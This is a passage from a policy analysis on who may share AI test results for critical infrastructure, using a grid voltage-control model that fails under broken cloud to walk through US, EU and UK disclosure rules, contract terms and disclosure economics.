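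The main gap in the federal protections is sharing between companies. As Indicated ISO/RTOs and Indicated Transmission Owners explain, information counts as CEII only if a federal agency produced or received it. If the fifth company emails its list to the other four, the protections do not apply. They also do not apply if FERC staff read the list at the company's office and leave without a copy. In 2016, FERC declined to set rules for sharing within the industry because it considered the existing voluntary arrangements sufficient.

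The petitioners now want standard terms for these exchanges, partly because files describing one region's grid often contain details of neighbouring grids. Someone refused data by one grid operator may therefore get the same data from another with weaker safeguards. The petitioners want more protection but warn that too much could obstruct research into making the grid more reliable.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

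Congress created a separate scheme in 2002 for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), which companies in any infrastructure sector can voluntarily give the government. CISA now runs the scheme. According to a page that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had online in 2018, PCII is exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Nobody may use it in civil litigation, and government bodies may not use it for regulatory purposes.

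Under procedures in the Code of Federal Regulations, CISA can share PCII with state and local governments and can issue warnings that conceal the source. The other four distribution companies would therefore get at most a warning, without the report behind it.

Whether an AI test report qualifies as critical infrastructure information depends on what the company tested. The definition in the U.S. Code (2024) includes security testing, but it includes past operational problems only to the extent that they relate to infrastructure being interfered with, compromised or incapacitated. A test of whether an intruder could cause model errors with false readings fits the definition well, but a routine test of how weather affects the model's performance fits less well because the definition mainly concerns attacks and similar conduct.

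The ban on regulatory use encourages companies to be frank, but it limits what regulators can do with the evidence. A state regulator could read about the cloud problem in a PCII report and be unable to order a repair based on it. But the ban applies to the submission, not the underlying facts, so the regulator could still use its ordinary powers to demand the same test results from the company.

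### NERC's rules on cyber system information

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the bulk-power system, including CIP-010, the standard on configuration records. Its glossary defines Bulk Electric System (BES) Cyber System Information as information about the grid's control computers that someone could use to gain unauthorised access to them or to threaten them. The definition excludes individual items that are harmless on their own, such as a device's name.

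The category applies to documents that never leave the company, unlike CEII and PCII. For the more important control systems, companies must identify this information, protect it and limit access to people who need it. They may authorise a vendor or another operator to see it. NERC's auditors can inspect it to check compliance, and a violation can lead to a penalty.

These rules would cover an AI test report if it showed how the model connects to the control network or listed the network addresses of its sensors. They would not cover a pass rate, and probably would not cover a list of weather conditions unless it also explained how to imitate them. The five companies' voltage systems would usually be exempt because those systems control local distribution. The details may change, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Virtualization Reliability Standards*, a proposal from September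 2025, would modify 11 security standards and 18 definitions.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Unlike CEII and PCII, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (also abbreviated CISA, like the agency) protects companies that share information directly with one another, as well as with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), companies that follow the Act's procedures are protected from lawsuits and antitrust liability, and the information they share is exempt from disclosure laws.

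The Act expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want one that lasts until 2035. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that House lawmakers introduced a spending bill on 8 December that would extend the Act again.

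Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long-term renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. Michael Daniel, who leads an industry group that shares threat intelligence, told Roll Call that existing sharing had changed little, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

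Even a permanent Act might not cover the cloud problem. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, and the U.S. Code (2021) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm an information system. Bad weather doesn't fit that definition, though a description of how an intruder could imitate the weather would be more likely to qualify for protection.

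The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Act does not specifically address AI or explicitly cover OT, though its definition of an information system includes industrial control systems such as SCADA. Daniel thinks one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to update them.

### Whom the fifth company should tell

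The fifth company now has to decide what to do about the cloud problem. The other four had clean records, but perhaps none of them simulated this weather. Suppose the model would also fail on their networks on ten afternoons a year, and a repair would take a year. If the fifth company says nothing, the other four will together have about 40 voltage excursions that a warning could have prevented.

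A warning also makes a leak more likely. If an attack that used the flaw would do as much harm as 1,000 ordinary excursions, silence would be better only if the warning raised the chance of such an attack by more than four percentage points (40/1,000). That seems unlikely for a confidential message to four companies. The companies could also protect themselves by returning to conventional control whenever solar output swings quickly, which would help against both false readings and real clouds.

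Higher stakes could change the answer. If an attack would be as bad as 100,000 excursions, an increase of only 0.04 percentage points would outweigh the benefit of the warning. A fault that could black out a region might justify more caution, although accidental failures would probably be more serious in that case too.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest telling the other operators promptly and the public later. If the company is in the United States, where state regulators oversee most local distribution, it might divide the information like this:

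| Recipient | What to send | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The three failed scenarios, with readings and commands | Confidentiality terms in the contract |
| The other four companies | The weather conditions, and advice to return to conventional control | A non-disclosure agreement, since the 2015 Act may not apply |
| The state regulator | The conditions, the number of failures and the temporary precautions | A confidential filing, because the regulator could not act on PCII |
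| CISA | How false readings could trigger the fault | PCII |
| The public, including the sixth company | The pass rate now, and the conditions after the repair | None needed |

This plan works badly for the sixth company, which may buy the model before it is repaired. The vendor could warn the company under a non-disclosure agreement, but has a commercial reason not to.

Rather perversely, the law also gives the fifth company better protection if it explains how a criminal could exploit the fault than if it warns its peers that the fault will occur on the next windy afternoon. Before it sends them anything, it must check whether its contract with the vendor allows it to share test results.

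## Trade secrets, contracts and fear of liability

Many software contracts forbid customers from sharing what they learn about a product, so the fifth company may not be legally allowed to warn the other four. Vendors, operators and the makers of the underlying models all have commercial reasons to withhold evidence. They may also avoid producing it at all because they fear a lawsuit or a fine.

### Trade secrets in models and test sets

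A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a vendor that shows its model freely to prospective buyers could lose that protection.

The strength of the vendor's case for secrecy depends on what the buyer wants to see. It is strongest for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. A test set also has some value to a competitor, which could train its own model on, say, 10,000 difficult network scenarios that the vendor spent years collecting. The test result reveals much less. A competitor that learns that the model failed 12 of the 10,000 scenarios cannot use that number to build a better model, though it could quote the number to potential customers. That gives the vendor a commercial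 reason to keep the result private, but it has little to do with protecting an invention.

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia. They report that suppliers are often reluctant to be open because of trade secrecy, which limits the evidence available to government buyers. They also report that worries about copyright keep some suppliers from explaining where their training data came from. Each finding comes from an interview with one government official, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

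Powell and Oswald suggest that a warranty can sometimes make up for missing information. The vendor would promise a maximum failure rate and pay if the model exceeded it. A vendor that expected frequent failures would lose money on this promise, so a generous warranty is some evidence of quality even if the buyer never sees test results. A warranty is less useful to a regulator, who wants to prevent outages rather than settle who pays for them.

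### Confidentiality clauses that bind the operator

The fifth company designed its 600 scenarios and paid to run them, but it may not be free to publish the results. If its contract defines confidential information to include the product's performance, the three failures are the vendor's confidential information as well as the company's.

Database companies have used terms like this for decades. Oracle's licences have long forbidden customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Programmers call such a term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. It is hard to tell how many industrial AI contracts contain one, because they are usually confidential too.

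Confidentiality clauses typically have an exception for disclosures required by law. The fifth company could therefore answer a formal demand from its regulator, but the exception would not cover a voluntary warning to the other four.

### Site data that operators keep from vendors

Operators also withhold evidence from vendors. CISA and its partners advise operators not to share sensitive data with externally hosted AI models, and warn that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government's orders. They also note that operational data can contain intellectual property that an operator does not want a vendor to train on. An operator might reasonably object to improving, for free, a product that the vendor then sells to other customers. Some of the people Powell and Oswald spoke to wanted contracts to limit such improvements.

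But a vendor that never sees site data will have trouble finding faults like the cloud problem. The agencies acknowledge that capturing safety-related edge cases is difficult and takes the operator's expertise. They prefer that the operator send selected data or summaries out of its OT network, without giving the vendor standing access to the network. In this case, the readings from the three bad afternoons might be enough for the vendor to find the fault.

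### Vendors that lack the model maker's results

Suppose the voltage model relies on a forecast of solar output, and the vendor bought the forecasting model from another company. Errors in the forecast may be causing the voltage model's failures on cloudy afternoons. The vendor may never have seen the forecasting company's test results, or may have seen them under an agreement that stops it from passing them on. Some laws oblige component suppliers to cooperate, but otherwise the vendor can share only what it negotiated the right to share.

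Even if the operator had both companies' results, it could not simply combine them. Powell and Oswald cite a warning in earlier research that statistical guarantees may not hold once several systems work together. If the forecasting company tested its model on hourly averages, a good score provides little information about the minute-to-minute swings that cause the trouble here.

The buyer may not know that there is a second model. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), a summary of a workshop that the technology trade association held in March, reports that AI is regularly switched on inside products already under contract, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, recommends that vendors above a set threshold disclose which outside models and components they use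 and in which countries these run, both when they win the contract and after any material change. The buyer would then know whom to ask for evaluation results, but the disclosure would not include the results themselves.

### Liability for recorded failures

Suppose the fifth company keeps using the model and, a year later, high voltage on a windy afternoon destroys equipment at a factory. The factory's lawyers will ask for the company's test records, and the report on the three failures would show that the company knew of the danger. A regulator could use the same report to justify a fine. If the company had never simulated broken cloud, it could say it did not know. A record of known failures matters even more where utilities are liable for outages only if they were grossly negligent, as in many US states, because it could prove gross negligence.

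Lawyers have used companies' own tests in this way. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* concerned a 1972 Ford Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Evidence of Ford's own crash tests helped persuade a California jury to award $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) cites press reports of other lawsuits over what manufacturers failed to disclose about drugs, medical devices and tobacco.

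Such cases show that test records can be expensive in court. It is harder to document whether companies test less as a result, since a test that was never run leaves no record. Some of the best evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods conducted more than 60 interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators told the client, and increasingly asked investigators not to write a final report because it might end up in court. The people interviewed were not a random sample, and they dealt with attacks that had already happened, so the findings may not carry over fully to AI tests, although a utility's lawyers would have much the same reason to discourage written test reports.

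Liability also gives companies a reason to test. A company can lose a negligence case because it skipped an obvious test, and claimants can cite the agencies' guidance even though it is voluntary. So a utility is unlikely to stop testing altogether. Fear of liability probably does more to discourage tests that nobody expects, such as a simulation of unusual weather, and to limit what engineers write down afterwards. Protected reporting schemes can reduce that fear, but only for the reports they cover.

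### What silence says about the results

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently published an argument that implies much of this secrecy should fail to hide bad results. Sellers with good results will publish them, so buyers can assume the worst of any seller who doesn't.

Suppose five vendors sell models that fail 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.5% of scenarios. Buyers know these rates but not which vendor has which. If nobody publishes, buyers treat every model as average, at 0.3%, so the two best vendors gain by publishing. The other three average 0.4%, which gives the vendor at 0.3% a reason to publish too. The last two average 0.45%, so the vendor at 0.4% also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the one vendor that hasn't published is the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

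The argument holds only if vendors lose nothing by publishing results, buyers know the vendors have results, vendors cannot lie, and buyers draw the right conclusion when a vendor stays silent. An independent tester can deal with lying, but the other conditions are doubtful in infrastructure.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure can stop the unravelling. Suppose a vendor earns an extra $100,000 each time buyers lower their estimate of its failure rate by 0.1 percentage points. Publishing costs $120,000, which covers lawyers, the removal of customers' network data and whatever competitors learn. The best vendor still publishes, because lowering buyers' estimate from 0.3% to 0.1% earns it $200,000. The silent vendors then average 0.35%, so the vendor at 0.2% can gain $150,000 and also publishes. The remaining silent vendors average 0.4%. The vendor at 0.3% would gain only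 $100,000, less than the cost of publishing, so it stays silent and buyers cannot tell it from the vendor at 0.5%.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that buyers may not know whether a seller has any information to disclose. Suppose 50 of 100 vendors have tested their models on realistic networks. Twenty-five found a failure rate of 0.1% and published it, and the other 25 found 0.5% and said nothing. The 50 untested models would have the same mix of good and bad, so their failure rates average 0.3%.

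| | Half of vendors have tested | 90% have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a good result | 25 | 45 |
| Hide a bad result | 25 | 45 |
| Have no result | 50 | 10 |
| Average failure rate of the silent vendors | 0.37% | 0.46% |

If only half of vendors have run a test, one that got a bad result can stay silent and pass for one that never ran it, and buyers will think its model is better than it is. This is much harder when nearly every vendor has run the test, because buyers can infer that a silent vendor probably got a bad result. A public list of the vendors that had run a particular test would therefore help buyers even if it contained no results.

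Buyers may also be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which people with private information disclosed the good news and withheld the bad. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told, at least without repeated feedback, and a utility that buys a new control system every 15 years gets very little of that.

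An outsider can infer little from an operator's silence about its test results. A local distribution company usually has no competitors, so it wins no customers by publishing a clean record, and publishing takes legal work and may weaken its security. Even a company with 600 clean trials might not publish them. A vendor's silence is more informative, particularly if the buyer knows that a test exists and has offered to keep the result confidential. The vendor then has few innocent reasons to refuse, although it may have promised another customer or the model maker not to share the result.

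### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring vendors to publish their results can lead them to produce fewer. In their model, firms decide whether to pay for information about their products' risks, and they will pay more for it if they can withhold unfavorable findings.

In a simple example using the numbers above, suppose an untested vendor had to publish any result. A test would be equally likely to lower buyers' estimate from 0.3% to 0.1%, gaining the vendor $200,000, or to raise it to 0.5%, losing the vendor the same amount. On average the vendor would gain nothing, so it would not pay for the test. Suppose instead that it could hide a bad result, that half of vendors had tested and that publishing was free. Buyers would start from an estimate of 0.37%, and the vendor would have an even chance of gaining about $267,000 with no risk of loss,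 so the test would be worth about $133,000 to it.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, firms can adjust their prices to what they learn, so a test keeps some value under compulsory disclosure. They conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure reveals more of what firms know but gives them less incentive to find out more.

A regulator could avoid the dilemma by requiring the test as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules already require specific tests of bicycle brakes and of mattresses' resistance to fire. But manufacturers have to test the brakes only for a 150-pound rider, not a heavier one. A list of required test scenarios for voltage control could similarly leave out broken cloud.

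Higher penalties for withholding information may not increase disclosure either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for hiding an estimate of an asset's value. The higher the damages, the less often the seller discloses. One likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about. This is a theoretical result about selling assets, and a regulator's fine might work differently because it does not go to the buyer.

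### Contract terms that operators can demand

An operator can overcome some of these obstacles through its contract. The agencies' December 2025 guidance recommends six kinds of terms for OT vendors. The table applies them to the distribution companies.

| Recommended term | What it could do for the distribution companies |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features | Tell them which functions rely on a learned model |
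| A software bill of materials, and information on where the models come from and run | Reveal that the product contains another company's forecasting model |
| Notice if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action | Warn them of the cloud problem |
| A policy on data use, covering storage, location and encryption | Let them stop the vendor from training on their readings |
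| Operation on site, or without a constant internet connection | Keep more of their readings inside their own networks |
| Control over when AI features are on | Let them return to conventional control on windy afternoons |

The notice term could solve the fifth company's immediate problem. If all five contracts contained it, the fifth company could report the three failures to the vendor, which would then have to warn the other four companies. The operators would not need to exchange anything directly.

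However, none of the six terms entitles an operator to the vendor's evaluation results or allows it to share its own. The guidance also recommends that contracts for cloud services set out what audits the customer can conduct.

Powell and Oswald go further, suggesting that contracts require suppliers to disclose accuracy test results, report and repair faults, and keep a dated copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred. An independent auditor could make spot checks and examine the supplier's intellectual property, held in escrow by a neutral party. The auditor could then check the supplier's figures without giving the buyer a copy of the model. A clause allowing customers to share their test results with one another and with the regulator would be a useful addition.

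### Whether small utilities can get these terms

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies, suggests that even large public buyers struggle to get this information. The main barrier to sharing information was that much of it was classified, which limited buyers to suppliers with cleared staff. Police organisations could not describe their needs to the whole market, so they kept returning to the same few companies. Firms that offered to test AI systems often lacked access to the training data and to details of how the customer would use the system.

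A distribution company that cannot reveal its network's weak points may have to choose a tester from the few firms it already trusts, or give an unfamiliar firm too little information to design a good test. Classified information creates a more severe version of this problem, but utilities rarely handle it.

According to CSIS, the Ministry of Defence's standard contract terms on intellectual property date from the era of patents and technical drawings and do not cover training data, model weights or evaluation datasets. The ministry's AI policy provides for access to some of these, but in practice access depends on the supplier's cooperation.

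Powell and Oswald write that suppliers often have "significant bargaining power" in negotiations. The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) lists AI among the markets that very large suppliers now dominate. Participants in techUK's workshop thought most vendors' disclosures were inadequate and that buyers lacked either the leverage or the knowledge to demand more. Buyers rarely even asked for model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose, data and limits, because most could not interpret them. This evidence comes from a single half-day event, but techUK represents technology companies and has no obvious reason to exaggerate their failings.

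These studies are small, and none is about small utilities. Still, a water company with 20 employees is unlikely to win concessions that a defence ministry could not. It may have nobody who can interpret an evaluation report, and the vendor would lose little revenue if it left. It has a better chance with a small vendor that needs customers, and with terms that a vendor can easily accept, such as a way to switch the AI off. Terms that would expose bad results will be the hardest to get.

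Small buyers can get better contracts if they use the same terms. Powell and Oswald point to model clauses from the City of Amsterdam and the European Commission, which a utility could adapt instead of paying a lawyer to write new ones. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns*, Australia has built its guidance on buying AI into the government's online marketplace, so officials see it as they buy.

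The five distribution companies could also negotiate together. A vendor might turn down one of them, but five may account for a large part of its sales. They would have to do this before signing or at renewal, since the vendor has little reason to reopen a contract midway. If the vendor still refused, they would need a regulator with the power to compel it.

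## What regulators can demand and what they may pass on

A regulator that can compel a company to hand over its test results may not be free to show them to anyone else. Separate rules limit who else may read the documents it obtains, partly so that companies will hand them over willingly.

A regulator can still act on a document it cannot share. If it read the fifth distribution company's report on the three failures under broken cloud, it could order that company to return to conventional control. It could also ask all five companies to simulate broken cloud and submit the results, which would alert the other four without revealing whose report prompted the request. This second option works only if the regulator knows that all five use the same model and has authority over all of them.

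### Which infrastructure AI the EU Act covers

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on registration summarises Annex III, point 2 as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The voltage model is not obviously a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as efficiency, automation or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor determines the system's intended purpose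 and could well describe voltage control as optimisation. But sustained high voltage can overheat equipment and start fires, so the exclusion probably would not apply.

Recital 55 of the original Act suggests the opposite. It describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as water-pressure monitors. On that reading, a guard that blocks dangerous commands is a safety component, but the model that issues the commands may not be. If the guard is a conventional program, it is probably not an AI system, and the Act's high-risk rules would then cover neither the guard nor the model. The Commission has drafted guidelines on classification. McCann FitzGerald's law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments on the draft until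 23 June.

If the model does count as high-risk, these are the main rules on who must tell whom:

| Rule | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The vendor writes it, and regulators can ask for it | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | The vendor informs the operator | 2 December 2027 |
| Supplier cooperation (Article 25(4)) | A supplier of models or components informs the vendor | 2 December 2027 |
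| Registration (Article 49(5)) | The vendor registers the system nationally | 2 August 2026 |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | The vendor informs the national authority | 2 August 2026 |
| Confidentiality (Article 78) | Limits what officials may disclose | 2 August 2025 |

### The new dates, and systems already on sale

The 2026 regulation postponed the requirements for documentation, instructions and supplier cooperation from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that the standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on a fixed date, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

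Registration and incident reporting are in other parts of the Act, so the earlier date still applies to them. This may make little difference in practice, because the rules that define a high-risk system also do not apply until December 2027, and an authority probably could not penalise a vendor for failing to register one before then.

The Act's treatment of existing products matters more for the five companies. A high-risk system already on the market on 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly after that date. A single sale by then exempts the whole product line. The vendor has already sold the voltage model to five companies, so it could sell the same design to a sixth in 2029 without writing the documentation the Act would otherwise require.

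This exemption could end if the vendor retrains the model to handle broken cloud, because all the high-risk duties apply if the change counts as significant. The regulation leaves open whether retraining counts, which gives the vendor some reason to prefer a small patch to a thorough fix. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which might help where a city runs its own electricity network.

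### Test reports that only a regulator can ask for

The technical documentation contains much of what an outsider would want. Annex IV of the Act requires it to describe the test procedures, test data and measures of accuracy, and to include test logs and dated, signed test reports. The vendor must keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Nobody outside the vendor has to read any of this before the system goes into service. The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that vendors of infrastructure systems assess themselves, without a "notified body", the independent assessor that the Act requires for some other systems. (The page does not yet reflect the 2026 regulation, but that regulation changed only the paragraph on regulated products.) The vendor checks its own quality management system and examines its own documentation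 against the Act's requirements, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Commission can later require outside assessors for infrastructure systems if self-assessment proves ineffective and enough assessors are available.

Outside scrutiny therefore depends on the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authority has full access to the vendor's documentation and training, validation and test data, as far as the authority's tasks require. To see source code, it must give reasons, show that it needs the code to judge compliance, and have found the vendor's documents and other tests insufficient.

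The vendor's documentation does not include the fifth company's 600 scenarios, because the vendor did not run them. The authority can still ask for the results under general EU product law, which Article 74 extends to companies that use AI systems, but it would have to know or guess that they existed.

### What the vendor must tell the operator

An operator gets much less information than the authority. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the level of accuracy the operator can expect, how the vendor measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The list doesn't include test reports, the number of trials or failed runs, so the accuracy figure may come without the details needed to judge it.

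The duty to describe known circumstances may be the most useful part for the distribution companies. Once the vendor learns that broken cloud affects accuracy, the instructions for a system covered by the Act have to mention it. The sixth company would then learn about the problem without seeing the fifth company's results.

An operator can also gain a right to more evidence by substantially modifying a high-risk system, which legally makes the operator its provider. The original vendor must then give the operator enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and let it test the system. But the operator also takes on all the vendor's duties, which is a heavy burden if it only wants a test report.

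### What suppliers must tell the vendor

The voltage model relies on another company's solar forecast, a dependence that Article 25(4) covers. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the vendor and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 regulation added AI models to the list of what such a supplier might provide, and made breaches punishable by fines. The distribution company is not a party to this agreement and gains no right to see what the supplier gives the vendor.

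*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how the rule could work. It is a legal analysis written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, so it has no figures on how often suppliers share evidence. It focuses on suppliers and vendors, with little on the organisations that use the finished system.

Its main finding is that the rule is written for a simpler supply chain than many products have. Article 25(4) refers to an agreement between the vendor and each supplier, but a vendor may not know who supplied its supplier. If the forecasting company bought its cloud data from a satellite firm, the voltage vendor would have no contract with that firm and might not know it was involved. Schnurr would instead let information pass along the existing contracts, from the satellite firm to the forecaster and then to the vendor. This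 is more practical, but the Act largely leaves out the links further up the chain, and each company that passes a result on could omit something.

For accuracy, Schnurr suggests that suppliers share average performance, how it varies with conditions, what might make it worse, and how they tested it. That would let the voltage vendor check whether the forecast fails under broken cloud. A supplier could refuse to share information that the vendor does not need for a specific duty under the Act. It could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service, unless it knew about such a use and had accepted it.

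These limits would suit large suppliers of AI models. CERRE discloses that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input, but says they bear no responsibility for the paper. There is still a reasonable argument for the limits, since a weather service cannot negotiate with every company whose software calls it.

Schnurr also proposes that suppliers could send their most sensitive evidence to a regulator or a trusted private body, which would check it without showing it to the vendor. Article 25(4) provides no stand-alone legal basis for either option, because the supplier owes its duty to the vendor. A contract could set up checks by a private body. Schnurr thinks checks by a regulator would require official guidance specifying when sending evidence to an authority satisfies the supplier's duty.

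### Registration and incident reports

Most high-risk systems in Annex III are registered in an EU database that is largely public and includes their instructions for use. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 49* page, infrastructure systems go into national registers instead. The page does not specify whether those registers must be public or secret, so access depends on each country. A buyer comparing rival voltage models might find no public source for their accuracy figures.

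If a vendor decides that a system in one of the Annex III categories poses too little risk to count as high-risk, it must enter the system in the EU database. This requirement has no exception for infrastructure. Read literally, the rules make it easier for the public to learn that a low-risk infrastructure system exists than that a high-risk one does.

Incident reports cover only harm that has happened. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines a serious incident to include death, serious damage to property, and "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Three failures in a simulator fit none of these categories. If high voltage later destroyed equipment at a factory, the vendor would normally have at most 15 days to report it, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page.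 The deadline is two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure, but it may seldom apply because most power cuts are reversible.

Even these reports may fall under other laws, because Article 73 narrows the duty for vendors that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 would have infrastructure incidents reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and only violations of fundamental rights reported under the AI Act. That could leave a gap, because NIS2 concerns events that compromise data or computer services. A model that makes a bad decision from accurate readings, on a network nobody has attacked, fits that description poorly. The vendor may also not be subject to NIS2, in which case the exception should not apply to it.

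### Official confidentiality, and where the three failures stop

Article 78, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets, source code and confidential business information they obtain. It also limits authorities' requests to what is strictly necessary and requires them to delete data they no longer need.

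According to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), these rules favour companies because "strictly necessary" is undefined and asserting confidentiality is often enough to obstruct access. The phrase restricts what an authority can ask for, but Article 78 also protects inspections and audits, and it leaves authorities free to exchange information with one another and issue warnings. No rule requires authorities to tell other operators what they have found, which may be the bigger obstacle.

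Suppose the five companies are in one EU country and test a new version of the model in 2028, so the exemption for older products does not apply. The fifth company again finds three failures in 600 scenarios. If an operator has reason to think that normal use of the system presents a risk to health or safety, Article 26 requires it to tell the vendor and the authority and to stop using the system. If the company judges that brief high voltage is not such a risk, it may never share the result.

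If the company does report it, the vendor has to add broken cloud to the instructions. If the model no longer meets the Act's requirements, the vendor must also correct the fault and inform its customers. All six companies can therefore learn of the weather condition, but the count of three in 600 goes no further than the vendor and the authority. The authority could ask the other four companies for their counts and calculate the pooled upper bound of 0.26%, but the Act does not require it to do so.

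### What grid auditors can inspect in the United States

NERC leaves most audits of compliance with its standards to six regional bodies. Federal rules require companies that own, operate or use the bulk-power system to give the auditors whatever information they need to enforce the standards. Auditors can read internal documents, interview staff and examine records of changes to control systems.

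None of the standards appears to require AI evaluation results. CIP-010 makes companies check that certain changes have not weakened their security controls, but a model can pass that check even if its voltage estimates are wrong. CIP-013, a supply-chain standard, makes them plan for vendors to disclose known security vulnerabilities. TOP-010 comes closest, because it requires transmission operators to have criteria for judging the quality of the analysis behind their real-time assessments of the grid. If an AI model contributed to that analysis, an auditor could reasonably ask how the company knew the model was good enough. A test report would be a natural answer, though the company could probably satisfy the standard with less.

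NERC's own rules restrict the sharing of confidential audit material, in addition to the federal secrecy laws. Since 2020, NERC and FERC have kept the names of companies that violate the security standards out of public filings. But NERC can send alerts to the industry, and it publishes anonymous lessons from past events, so it could warn companies about AI and broken cloud without identifying anyone.

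In the water sector, the federal regulator might not receive the evidence. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated systems. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so, but they do not have to submit the assessment.

The fifth company's relevant regulator is the state utility commission, because NERC's standards mostly exclude local distribution. A commission can usually demand a utility's records. In a formal case, consumer advocates and other parties may see them too if they agree to keep them confidential. The result tends to stay within the state, so if the other four companies are in other states, their commissions would have to know what to ask for. Commissions generally lack authority over vendors, so they can only tell the utility to obtain the vendor's test reports,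 and the utility's contract may not entitle it to them.

Congress is considering bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but none has become law. A law requiring developers to submit these models to outside evaluation might give some assurance about the model to an operator whose control-room assistant runs on one. The operator would still have to test the assistant on its own network, and a requirement on developers would not by itself give anyone else the results of those tests. Such a law probably would not cover a small, specialised model for switching capacitors.

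### Sector regulators in the United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law comparable to the EU's. In 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply a common set of principles in their own sectors. Ofgem is therefore responsible for AI in electricity and gas, Ofcom in communications, the Drinking Water Inspectorate in drinking water, and the Office of Rail and Road on the railways.

Ofgem's May 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in energy describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. It aims for AI that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance is voluntary and does not require companies to send Ofgem their test results. It still has some force, because a company that ignored it might have trouble defending itself after an accident.

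Ofgem's power to see evidence comes from older rules. Licence conditions require network companies to supply information on request. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 also allow Ofgem to inspect the larger companies, which in distribution are those that could cut off more than 250,000 customers. Ofgem could use these powers to obtain the fifth company's test report, although neither set of rules specifically required the company to run the test.

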